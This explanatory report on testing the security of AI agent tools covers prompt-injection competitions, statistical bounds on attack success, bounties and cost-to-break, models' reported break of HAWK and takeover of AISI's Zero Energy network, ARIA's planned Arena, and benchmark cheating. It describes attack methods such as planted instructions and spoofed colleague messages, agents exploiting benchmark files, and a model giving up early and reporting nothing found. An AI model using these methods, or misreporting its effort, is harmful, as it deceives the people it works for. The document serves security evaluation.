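In these competitions, people mostly attacked one agent at a time. Some of the findings should still apply to the hinge purchase, because the buyer's agent reads a quotation as text, much as an assistant reads an email. If planted text can take over an agent in a competition, a supplier can probably do the same with text in a quotation. Even the strongest models sometimes failed, which is a good reason to put a filter or a payment check around them.

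These competitions provide much less evidence about failures that need a conversation or a second agent. In *LLMail-Inject*, the attacker sent one email and never saw a reply, whereas a supplier can negotiate for days and learn a little from every counter-offer. A supplier can also obtain the budget by asking an ordinary question, which none of the filters in that competition would have been expected to catch. The competitions also did not test whether two suppliers can combine what each has learned, or whether the buyer's own agents pass an attack along. The AgentBeats competition did set attacking programs against defending ones, but again with one defender at a time, and ARIA's Arena has not yet opened.

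A competition for the hinge filter could reuse much of what has already worked:

- Each entrant controls the agents of one or two of the five suppliers. Honest agents, identical for everyone, play the rest.
- Every negotiation has a new budget, and the entrant finishes by entering an estimate of it. A program counts any estimate within £500.
- The filter is on in a random half of the counted negotiations. An entrant may see the filter's verdicts while practising, as a supplier with its own copy would.
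- Entrants get 500 practice negotiations, as the filter's claim allows. Those who use software compete in a separate track.
- The largest prizes go to the first person to find each distinct method. Smaller ones go to people who find honest messages that the filter blocks.
- The organiser replays every winning method several times with new budgets, then gives the filter's maker 30 days before publishing.

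Comparing the two halves would show how much the filter helps, and negotiations in which all the suppliers are honest would show how often a good guess looks like a leak. The organiser would randomly assign entrants to one supplier or two to find out whether two suppliers are more dangerous than one.

The main obstacle is cost. Irarrázaval paid a little over $500 for 6,000 emails, or about 8 cents each. A negotiation would probably cost more, because it might take 40 messages between six agents. At 50p per negotiation, 200 entrants who used all their practice runs would cost the organiser £50,000 in model fees. That is more than the prize fund of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

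## What attack results say about a skilled attacker

If the competition for the hinge filter ends without any supplier learning the budget, the results show only that these entrants did not learn it. The filter's maker cannot conclude that no supplier could, but can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often attacks like theirs would succeed.

### What 300 failures prove

If n attacks are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 300 attacks, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A filter that fails 1% of the time or more would therefore stop all 300 attacks less than one time in 20. When all 300 attacks fail, statisticians say that the filter's failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

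To get the bound for any number of trials, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, so that n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if none of n trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred negotiations without a leak therefore give a bound of 3%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. The true rate may be above zero even when no failures are observed. For example, a filter with a true failure rate of 0.5% would block all of 300 attacks 22% of the time. A single leak in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

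Suppliers sometimes guess the furniture maker's budget, so the rule doesn't apply directly to the maker's disclosure rule. Suppose they name the budget to within £500 in 21 of 300 attacked negotiations, and in 18 of 300 where the buyer reveals nothing. Leaks seem to add one percentage point, but the 95% upper limit on that difference is 4.3 points, and the maker claimed no more than 2 points. At the same percentages, the tester would need about 3,300 negotiations of each kind to support the claim.

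The main problem is that p is an average over the attacks the tester happened to use, and a larger sample does not fix this. Suppose a supplier can choose among 1,000 wordings, of which one always works and the rest never do. A tester who picks wordings at random has a 74% chance of seeing no leak in 300 tries. After seeing no leak, the tester would report a rate below 1%, which is correct because the true average is 0.1%. But a supplier who finds the wording that works will learn the budget every time.

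If one attack makes up a share d of the trials and succeeds with probability s, it adds d × s to the average success rate p, so s can be no higher than p ÷ d. If p is below 1%, an attack that made up a tenth of the trials succeeds less than 10% of the time. For an attack that made up one trial in 1,000, the formula gives a limit of 1,000%, so that attack could succeed every time and p could still be below 1%.

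The filter PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no failures in 80 static cases. By the rule of three, that would put its failure rate below 4%, but the adaptive attacker that Nasr and colleagues used broke 71% of the cases.

### From one attempt to a hundred

About 3.3% of attempts in the Agent Red Teaming competition succeeded. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3.3%, that is 29% after 10 attempts and 97% after 100.

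Real attempts are seldom independent, partly because some targets are much weaker than others. Each row in this table of invented numbers has the same average success rate per attempt. The attacker gets one target at random and keeps attacking it.

| Targets | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally weak | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Half fall to 0.1% of attempts, half to 6.5% | 3.3% | 25% | 55% |
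| One in 30 always falls, the rest never do | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

When some targets are weaker than others, the variation helps an attacker who can choose among them but hurts one who is limited to a single target. In the last row, a thief willing to rob any company only has to find the weak one.

An average over uneven targets can mislead the owner of a strong system too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, or 38%. Irregular, a security testing company, groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, and according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model solved none of the seven in the top group. Seven failures are weak evidence, however. Even if the seven were a random sample of such targets, the true success rate could be as high as 35%. (The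 rule of three is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

Repeating attacks also makes a test look bigger than it is. Suppose the 300 trials were 30 attacks run 10 times each. If an attack gets nearly the same response every time, the tester has learned about 30 attacks, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size,

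effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per attack and r measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With r at 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55. When every attack has failed, the results give no way to estimate r, so a careful tester assumes that it is 1.

Attackers who learn from the replies have the opposite effect, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. Which effect will be larger is hard to know in advance. For the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, the success rate for one attempt was 4.7%. If attempts were independent, that would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. The prediction was close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, probably because some cases were much harder than others.

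A tester should therefore publish a curve of the share of cases broken against the amount the attacker has spent. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attacker was still making progress when the money ran out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, up to 100 million tokens for each attack on a simulated company network, and the model's results were still improving at that limit. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising such limits also changes how fast attackers seem to be improving, so two testers with different limits could disagree about both how capable attackers are and how fast they are improving.

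Averages also hide bad runs. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends running an agent several times on each task and reporting the worst result and the variation as well as the mean.

### Putting a price on a break

The furniture maker can't tell from any of these rates whether an attack would be worth a supplier's money. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating systems by their cost-to-break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness. In Schechter's example, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who only wants money, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

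Suppliers can often spread the cost of finding an attack over many buyers. Suppose finding a way to get the budget past the hinge filter costs £20,000, and the method then works 40% of the time. If knowing the budget lets a supplier charge £1,000 more, each use brings in £400 on average and costs about 50p. No supplier would spend £20,000 to cheat one furniture maker, but the method pays for itself after about 50 buyers, and a supplier with 200 customers who all use the filter would clear about £60,000.

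Schechter argues that a market can establish both upper and lower bounds on cost-to-break. Buying an attack gives an upper bound, and doesn't require the consent of the company whose product is attacked. If a company pays £5,000 for a working attack on a rival's filter, a thief could have bought it for the same price, so the filter's cost-to-break is at most £5,000. Schechter suggests that a trusted third party confirm the purchase without giving the rival the details, because the rival could otherwise use them to fix its filter at the buyer's expense.

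To support a lower bound on the cost of breaking its product, a maker can offer a fixed reward for every distinct weakness, repair each one, and continue until the reports stop. The reward is then the lower bound it can claim. A maker that doesn't know how much to offer can start low and raise the reward over time, to avoid overpaying for weaknesses that are easy to find.

Schechter's example of a lower bound is the prizes of up to $200,000 that the company RSA offered for breaking its keys. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* explains that entrants were given a list of huge numbers, each the product of two primes, and had to find those primes. The numbers varied in size, so observers could see how far attackers had got before they reached the sizes in everyday use. RSA has since ended the contest, so an unsolved number no longer means that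 anyone is passing up a prize. People still work on the numbers, and Cook's *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu factored the 260-digit one in September 2026.

A maker of agent tools could copy the range of sizes by offering small prizes for breaking deliberately weakened versions of its filter. If entrants progress from breaking the weakest version to breaking the second strongest in a month, the full version will probably be broken soon.

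A tester can also pay for an attack directly instead of offering a prize. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests giving an agent a budget of, say, $10,000 to break into a benchmark's own software, and treating the software as effectively secure if the agent fails. The paper describes this as a coarse measure, not a guarantee. The advantage is that the tester knows how much effort went into the attack, which is the main information missing when a prize goes unclaimed.

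### Why nobody claimed the prize

Suppose the filter's maker offers £10,000 for a working attack and nobody claims the money. The maker can conclude that the cost-to-break is at least £10,000 only if capable people tried to break the filter, or at least estimated the cost and decided it wasn't worth trying.

Experts may decide not to search for a weakness even when an attack would be cheap. Suppose the prize is £10,000 and a search costs an expert £4,000, with a 50% chance of finding a weakness. The expected cost of a break is £8,000, which is less than the prize. But if the expert thinks there is also a 50% chance that somebody else will report the same weakness first, the search brings in only £2,500 on average, so the expert doesn't search. If everyone capable reasons like this, the prize goes unclaimed and the maker's lower bound on the cost of a break is wrong. Many people will also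 turn down a fair bet that could lose them £4,000.

Schechter assumes that people who find weaknesses sell to the highest bidder. If so, a prize attracts them only while it beats every other offer. To the supplier with 200 customers, a method that works 40% of the time is worth about £80,000, or eight times the prize. The prize could therefore go unclaimed even if someone had found a method for £500, because they could have sold it elsewhere. Most finders are not criminals, and some report weaknesses for nothing, so an unclaimed prize is still some evidence that a working method is expensive to find. But that evidence gets weaker as the value of an attack rises above the prize.

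A finder may quietly sell a weakness to several buyers, charging each less than the reward. Schechter offers a partial solution, which is that one of those buyers can profit by reporting the weakness to the maker if the maker accepts anonymous reports. Most competitions need to know whom they are paying, so they would have to arrange a way to pay anonymous reporters.

Attackers can also wait for a rising reward to grow. Schechter argues that whoever can break the system most cheaply won't wait long, because someone else will step in once the reward covers their own costs. The final price is therefore close to the second-lowest cost, not the lowest. If an attacker with an unreleased AI model could break the filter for £2,000 and everyone else would need £50,000, that attacker could let the reward climb almost to £50,000 before claiming it. Until then, anyone who took the unclaimed reward as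 the cost of breaking the filter could put that cost at up to 25 times its true value.

A maker who wants a firmer lower bound could pay several skilled teams for a fixed number of days, plus a bonus for a break. Unlike an unclaimed prize, this costs money even if every team fails, but the maker can then report how much work failed.

### How HAWK lost half its strength

Cryptography offers the best evidence that public attacks expose weaknesses. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes candidate algorithms so that anyone can look for flaws before people depend on them. An earlier candidate, SIKE, looked strong until researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. Researchers have scrutinized AES, the standard cipher since 2001, more than almost any other algorithm, and no one has broken the full version.

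Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model fees. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas.

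For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could restore the lost strength by doubling the key size, but small keys were one of the main reasons to choose HAWK. The public process exposed the weakness before any product used HAWK, though later than hoped.

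The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green also argues that too few people have studied the hard problems behind this kind of cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. So "two years of expert review" gives the elapsed time but little indication of how many hours of skilled work went into breaking this particular scheme. A filter that has been through a 30-day competition has had much less scrutiny than HAWK had.

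The $100,000 also differs from HAWK's cost-to-break in Schechter's sense, which is an expected cost and so includes failed searches. If only one such search in four succeeded, the expected cost would be about $400,000. The figure applied only until the method was published, because later attackers can read it and pay only to run it. According to Green, the code takes a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers published as a challenge.

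Anthropic told the scheme's designers about the break in June and published it on 28 July. For at least four weeks, the scheme appeared unbroken in the public record although a break already existed. Anthropic was practising responsible disclosure, but the record would have looked the same if a malicious attacker had found the break and kept it secret.

Anthropic's account also shows how little a failed attack can mean. Two copies of the model examined the idea behind the HAWK attack. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work. On AES, the model at first made no serious attempt and reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on this problem, it eventually made the best attack on a weakened, 7-round version of AES between 200 and 800 times faster. (That attack is still far from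 practical.)

Testers of agent tools should therefore read what their attackers did in failed runs. If the attacker gave up early in 100 of 300 negotiations, the tester has at most 200 real trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.5%.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network had stronger defences than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The attacking models had to take control of the company's research systems without human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost.

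| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, it would have reported that no attack on the network succeeded. But GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, broke in on all 12 of its runs. By the same statistics used to bound a failure rate, its success rate is above 78% with 95% confidence. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

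Constantin leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost, $168, is a better guide to what a break would cost an attacker, who can't count on getting the luckiest run.

Neither figure is the cost of breaking into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and some standard Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. These differences made the attack easier. But the network also lacked cloud services, real users and the old equipment that often gives attackers a way in. Real companies make configuration mistakes too, even when experts have reviewed their designs.

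According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Any attack result should be read as the minimum an attacker can do, because a model that fails a test might still succeed with better support.

Zero Energy tested break-ins to computers, which the claim about the hinge filter doesn't cover. Break-ins still matter to the furniture maker, because a supplier who can read the budget directly from the buyer's server doesn't need to extract it from an agent.

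### How quickly attackers improve

AISI tracks attackers' progress by the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months (both quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one. Newer models have improved faster than either estimate.

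A tester can't use this to calculate how long a filter will stay effective. AISI calls such measures inexact, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. Models may also improve at writing persuasive quotations at a different rate than at breaking into networks.

In mid-2026, AISI found that the best models with downloadable weights were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at security tasks, though it cautioned that the gap might not stay the same for the latest jumps in capability. Attackers can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A tester who can use the strongest closed model with its safeguards off, as AISI did, may therefore see what ordinary attackers will have about half a year later. A tester who uses last year's model to save money is testing the filter against a model that attackers have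 already replaced.

### A result that someone can check

On the evidence so far, the filter's maker could claim only that a particular attacker, with a particular budget, did no better than a stated amount on a stated date, not that its product is secure against skilled attackers. The maker should use practice results to choose that attacker and then count only its results in new negotiations, because the attacker that does best out of 60 in practice will have been partly lucky.

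With invented numbers, the statement could look like this:

- Tool and date: version 3.1 of the filter, tested from 2 to 20 November 2026.
- Attacker: a search program running on a frontier model (the maker gives the exact version), which did best in practice out of three programs and 57 people.
- Access: the attacker controlled two of the five suppliers, owned a copy of the filter and could keep notes.
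- Budget: 500 practice negotiations and £1,000 in model fees. It then played 40 sets of 100 counted negotiations, starting each set with the notes it had at the end of practice.
- Result: it named the budget to within £500 in 268 of 4,000 negotiations with the filter on and 1,480 of 4,000 with the filter off. When the buyer revealed nothing, it guessed correctly in 240 of 4,000.
- Bound: with the filter on, this attacker gained at most 1.6 percentage points over guesswork, with 95% confidence. The 40 sets varied no more than chance would predict, so the maker treated the negotiations as independent.
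- Curve: the attacker's success in practice stopped rising after about 300 negotiations.
- Usefulness: with honest suppliers, the buyer completed 91% of purchases with the filter and 93% without it.
- Prize: £5,000 for a working attack went unclaimed for six weeks. The maker does not know how many capable people tried, so it claims no minimum cost-to-break.
- Not covered: attackers with larger budgets, different methods or models released after 20 November 2026.

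## Setting attackers and defenders against each other in a live arena

The statement about the hinge filter describes one attacker on one date, against a filter that didn't change. In a market, a supplier that fails in March tries something else in April, and the filter's maker repairs the leaks it hears about. A live arena allows for these changes. It is a contest in which several teams' agents deal with one another, and the teams can revise their agents between rounds.

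### What live interaction adds

In an arena the defender learns as well as the attacker, unlike in an adaptive test, so the results partly measure how quickly a tool's maker notices and fixes leaks. Suppose that with one filter, suppliers learn the budget in 10% of negotiations in the first month but only 2% by the third, while with a rival filter they learn it in 5% throughout. A test in the first month would favour the rival. A buyer who expects to use a filter for years might reasonably prefer the first one, as long as its maker keeps fixing leaks.

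In an arena, the other parties also have goals. Benchmark designers usually script the honest suppliers, which then do only what the designers thought of. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) makes the related criticism that static benchmarks fix both the attacks and the forbidden behaviours in advance. Each supplier's agent in an arena belongs to a team that wants it to do well, so it might lie about its stock or trade what it knows about the buyer for a competitor's price list. Even a supplier that nobody has told to attack has a reason to find out the buyer's budget if it is trying to get a high price.

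Protections can also interfere with one another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe trade-offs between different kinds of security, and between security and usefulness. For example, if suppliers encrypt their messages, an eavesdropper can't read them, but neither can a tool that looks for price fixing.

Finally, some tools work only if the other side cooperates. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) describes a manufacturer that uses an agent to look for a component but does not know whether the suppliers' agents are giving accurate information. The centre, which has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, hopes to use zero-knowledge proofs to let a supplier prove that it made its products by a certain process without revealing commercially sensitive data.

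Such a tool could work perfectly between two copies of the same agent and still be of little use to the furniture maker. If only three of ten suppliers' agents can produce the proof, the buyer has to deal with the other seven without it or turn them away. A test with strangers' agents would measure that loss. Samuele Marro's team had two agents negotiate a contract and enforce it with a program on a blockchain. Marro told ARIA that the next step is to try 10, 100 or 1,000 agents.

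### ARIA's plan for an Arena

ARIA intends its Arena to supply much of the "empirical confidence" promised in its programme. It will host downloadable benchmarks and live challenges. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March to find a company to build the Arena, describes two kinds of entrant. ARIA also plans to enter its own agents. The last column of the table applies the rules to the hinge purchase.

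| Entrant | What it scores points for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | Completing its task while respecting its own policies | A buyer's agent gets the hinges and keeps the budget secret |
| Red team | Making another agent break its policy | A supplier's agent obtains the budget, whether or not it sells any hinges |
| ARIA's baseline agent | The same as an ordinary team | A standard buyer for other teams to improve on |
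| ARIA's baseline red team | The same as a red team | A standard dishonest supplier for every buyer to face |

Under these rules, a red team earns nothing for just preventing a purchase. A supplier that keeps the buyer's agent talking for a week would lower the buyer's score without raising its own, so attacks of this kind may be less common in the Arena than in a real market.

The agents report their completed tasks before the organisers assign scores. An agent may not detect that it has leaked the budget, so the organisers would need to check its report against the Arena's transcripts and payment records.

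ARIA proposes to plot the two main scores, utility and security, on one graph. The secondary measures are cost and generalisation, which is how well an agent performs across different challenges. ARIA also argues that security becomes part of utility over a long enough period, because an insecure agent is less useful.

One season may be too short to reveal rare but ruinous leaks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each week of a leak that ruins its owner. About 89% of such agents would finish a 12-week season without one (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89), and their results would look as good as those of secure agents. Plotting security separately helps only if red teams attack often enough to expose the weakness.

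Anyone may enter at any time, and ARIA plans to record the leading agents and red teams every quarter. It has tentatively set aside £250,000 a quarter to divide among the active challenges, plus a £1 million grand prize each season. If ten active challenges split the money equally, each would be worth £25,000 a quarter. A red team that found a powerful attack early might therefore save it for the grand prize, since using it sooner would give defenders a chance to fix the weakness. ARIA could discourage this by paying most for the first demonstration of each new attack.

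Every quarter, ARIA can add or retire challenges and may restrict the computing power or the types of model that entrants use. ARIA's *Programme Thesis Scaling Trust* (2026) adds that the organisers may run a challenge several times to obtain statistically significant results. Entrants can keep their agents private while they compete, but ARIA will ask them to publish their work afterwards, including model weights where relevant and safe.

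### From a digital platform to a small economy

The March plan scheduled prototypes for May and June 2026, a first public version for July to September, and a full launch for October. ARIA wanted its partner to begin with a digital Arena, then add simulations of the physical world, and later bring in sensors and robots. It set aside about £10 million for three years of this work.

ARIA has since made the plan more ambitious and delayed the opening. It now describes a physical site in the UK that will house a miniature economy, with agents in charge of its organisations. The agents will trade with and pay one another, control machinery, and sell actual goods and services. Some entrants will aim to make their organisations succeed, while red teams will earn rewards by showing where the others are weak. ARIA is building the site with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and expects it to go live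 in early 2027.

Andon Labs has relevant experience. According to a profile by AI Engineer, its Vending-Bench 2 test has a model run a simulated business for a year, dealing with suppliers and disruptions, and scores the model on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents can trade, collaborate or start price wars, and each receives its own score. ARIA had listed the Arena as a related project in its March request.

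ARIA has released an initial specification and is asking for comments on it through Discord. The rules and prizes above date from February and March, before ARIA had chosen its partners, so some may have changed. The Arena has not opened, so there is no evidence yet that any tool does well in it.

A physical economy would test things a simulation can leave out, such as a supplier delivering bad hinges, a payment service adding a fee, or a machine breaking down. But physical trade is slow. An organisation that makes three purchases a day would need 100 days to complete 300 negotiations, while software could run them in an afternoon.

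As a partial solution, the thesis proposed combining the physical site with a realistic simulation that teams could use from anywhere in the world. Testers could use the simulation to measure how often a tool fails, and the site to check whether the simulation leaves out anything important.

### Why a ranking can mislead

A score from live matches depends on who else entered, unlike a filter's leak rate on a fixed test. A buyer's agent that leaks its budget in only 2% of matches may be secure, or the suppliers it faced may have been weak attackers.

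Even with unlimited matches, there may be no correct way to rank the teams. Suppose three teams each enter a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent. In a match, each team's supplier's agent tries to learn the other team's budget, and the team that better protects its own budget wins.

| Team | Its supplier's method | Its buyer resists | Its buyer falls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Planted instructions | Leading questions | False messages from a colleague |
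| B | Leading questions | False messages from a colleague | Planted instructions |
| C | False messages from a colleague | Planted instructions | Leading questions |

A usually beats B, because B's buyer falls for A's planted instructions and A's buyer resists B's leading questions. For similar reasons, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. None of them is best overall, so a company choosing among the three buyer agents would need to know which method its own suppliers are likely to use.

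Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win about 91% of the time. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise.

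If the stronger team in each pairing wins 70% of the time, A, B and C each win half of their matches overall. Their long-run ratings are therefore equal, and Elo predicts an even contest every time, even though every match has a clear favourite.

Now suppose a fourth team, D, enters an exact copy of B's agents. Every team plays every other equally often until the ratings settle.

| Team | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average | Elo rating compared with B |
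|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 70% | 57% | 35 points higher |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% | 50% | – |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 30% | 43% | 35 points lower |
| D | 30% | 50% | 70% | – | 50% | Equal |

A now ranks first and C last, although nobody has improved. The ratings also predict that A will beat C 60% of the time, but C wins 70% of their matches.

ARIA's Arena is likely to contain agents that are near-copies of each other, because ARIA is funding template agents for entrants to build on and will ask competitors to publish their work after competing. If half the buyers' agents share the template's weaknesses, a red team that specialises in those weaknesses could top the rankings while posing little threat to anyone else.

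Other fields will face the same problem if they adopt competitive rankings, which *The Cyber Autonomy Arena* (Singer, Adiga and colleagues, 2026) proposes for network security. In March, ARIA had not chosen a ranking method and expected to refine its scoring with its partner and the contestants.

### Fixed opponents and full match tables

One remedy is to have every entrant also play a few opponents that never change. Suppose leaks in ordinary matches fall from 20% to 10% between two quarters, but leaks to an unchanged red team stay at 20%. The drop probably happened because the other red teams got worse or strong ones left, not because the buyers' agents became safer overall.

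ARIA's baseline agents could serve this purpose if ARIA kept their instructions and models unchanged. But entrants would gradually learn to beat them, so ARIA should keep some reference opponents private and replace them a few at a time. Running the old and new opponents side by side for a quarter would show how much harder the new ones are to beat.

The organisers should also publish the result of every pairing, with the number of matches, instead of only a ranking. Readers could then see cycles and treat near-identical entrants as one when they calculate averages. With 40 buyers' agents and 30 red teams, there are 1,200 pairings. At 100 negotiations per pairing and 50p per negotiation, the full table would cost £60,000, or about 25% of the prize money for one quarter.

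A full table also lets a buyer look at the worst result as well as the average. Suppose one filter leaks in 5% of negotiations against each of 20 red teams. A second leaks in 1% against 19 of them and 60% against the last, for a lower average of about 4%. But if the last team's method becomes known, any supplier can use it, and the first filter is then much safer.

The worst of many results partly reflects bad luck, though. With 100 negotiations per pairing, the first filter's worst result would typically be about 9%, even though its true rate is 5% against everyone. The organisers should therefore rerun the worst pairings and report the new figure.

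### The case for an arena and the doubts about it

ARIA's main argument is that tools need "Security by Scrutiny", since a tool that seems secure only because nobody has examined it may fail once somebody does. The Arena could provide a lot of scrutiny because red teams can win money and ARIA wants anyone to be able to use the results, eventually including transcripts. The thesis proposes making material open by default after 60 days, with a responsible release process for vulnerabilities. People who didn't compete could then look for failures that the scoring missed.

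The thesis also argues that ARIA can be neutral in a way that "no single AI labs, or for-profit organisation" could be. This is partly convincing, because ARIA does not sell a model, whereas companies whose models were the targets helped fund Gray Swan's competitions. But Gray Swan, itself a company, ran those competitions with help from government institutes, so a mixed arrangement can also work.

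ARIA has a stake in the outcome because it funds some of the potential competitors. Its *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects and says that integrated tools and agents will compete in the Arena. As preparation, ARIA funded 14 short discovery projects between December 2025 and February 2026, some of them on aspects of Arena design. Their subjects included adversarial games, automated benchmarking of agent interactions, and an agentic challenge for securing industrial infrastructure. Three of the discovery project leaders, Davide Crapis, Martin Kleppmann and Marro, now lead or co-lead funded tooling projects.

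Funding people who already know the subject is sensible, and nothing suggests that ARIA will favour them. Outside teams may still worry about favouritism, especially as ARIA chooses the challenges. ARIA's thesis proposes a board from academia, industry and civil society to rule on changes to challenges. The board would do more to reassure outside teams if it could also check that funded teams do not see new challenges before everyone else.

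Competition may also push teams towards secure designs. ARIA wants secure interactions "to emerge as winning strategies", but whether they win depends on how often red teams appear. Suppose a team earns one point for each completed purchase and loses five for each leak. A careful agent completes 60% of purchases and leaks in 1% of attacks, while a relaxed agent completes 80% and leaks in 10%. The table assumes that attacks do not affect how many purchases the agents complete.

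| Share of negotiations with a red team | Careful agent, points per 100 negotiations | Relaxed agent, points per 100 negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 57.5 | 55 |
| One in ten | 59.5 | 75 |

The careful agent wins when half the suppliers are attackers but loses badly when one in ten is. An arena with too few red teams would therefore reward weak security, while too many could reward agents so cautious that no real business would want them. ARIA could publish each agent's results against honest suppliers and red teams separately, so that buyers could weight them by the share of attackers they expect.

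Teams may also build agents that are good at the Arena's challenges and little else. In the AgentBeats competition, one team ranked much lower on the hidden scenarios than on the public ones. ARIA's generalisation score and its rotation of challenges should help with this. But if every challenge changes, nobody can tell whether this year's agents are better than last year's, so ARIA should keep some challenges for several seasons.

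Chance is a bigger problem in an economy than in separate negotiations. The results of twenty organisations that trade with one another are not independent, because one bankruptcy can ruin several customers. If the same economy ran again, a different organisation might come first. Even with independent matches, a team that wins 60 out of 100 could plausibly have a true win rate from about 50% to 69%. A £1 million prize may therefore go to the luckiest of several equally good teams. That is acceptable in a contest, but a narrow win is weak evidence for a company choosing a tool.

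Some teams will also have far more computing power than others. The thesis promises smaller teams credits, hardware kits and grants, but the March request explicitly does not aim to guarantee fairness across hardware or computing budgets. More computing power can matter a great deal, as Kurakin and colleagues found when they gave their attacker more tries.

AI Village's *HalCTF*, a contest for autonomous hacking agents at the DEF CON security conference, asks entrants to submit their agents as packaged software instead of bringing their own graphics processors. This should narrow the gap between rich and poor teams. However, a real attacker may have plenty of money, so an arena with strict limits could understate the danger. Publishing what each team spent alongside its results would let readers judge both how good a design is and how strong the attackers it faced were.

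It is also uncertain how far the results will apply elsewhere. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* gives the programme's aim as technology readiness level 7, which normally means a prototype that works in its intended operating environment. A site with real products and machines is closer to such an environment than a simulation, but its agents know that other entrants are trying to break them, and its customers may not behave like a furniture maker's. ARIA lists how to transfer the challenges safely into real-world use as an open question.

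A failure in the Arena would be easier to apply elsewhere than a high ranking. If a red team's supplier obtained the budget despite the hinge filter, the maker could use the transcript to repeat the negotiation with new budgets and find out whether the filter fails consistently. The furniture maker could then ask for the same test on the version it planned to buy, even if its own suppliers were nothing like the Arena's teams.

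## Protecting the test from cheating, leaks and ageing

A benchmark or arena is software, so agents can attack it. Agents in a security test are good at finding weaknesses, and they may find one in the scoring program before they find any in the tool being tested. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi and colleagues describe three problems with security benchmarks: agents exploit flaws in them, their contents go out of date, and what agents do during a run can make the result uncertain.

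### Flaws in the benchmark

Suppose the tester of the hinge filter saves each run's budget in a file that the supplier's agent can reach. An agent that reads the file will name the budget every time, and the filter will look useless even though no message leaked anything. Cheating can also make a filter look better than it is. If every test supplier has a name like "Supplier_3", the filter's maker could program it to recognise the test and block far more than it would in real trade.

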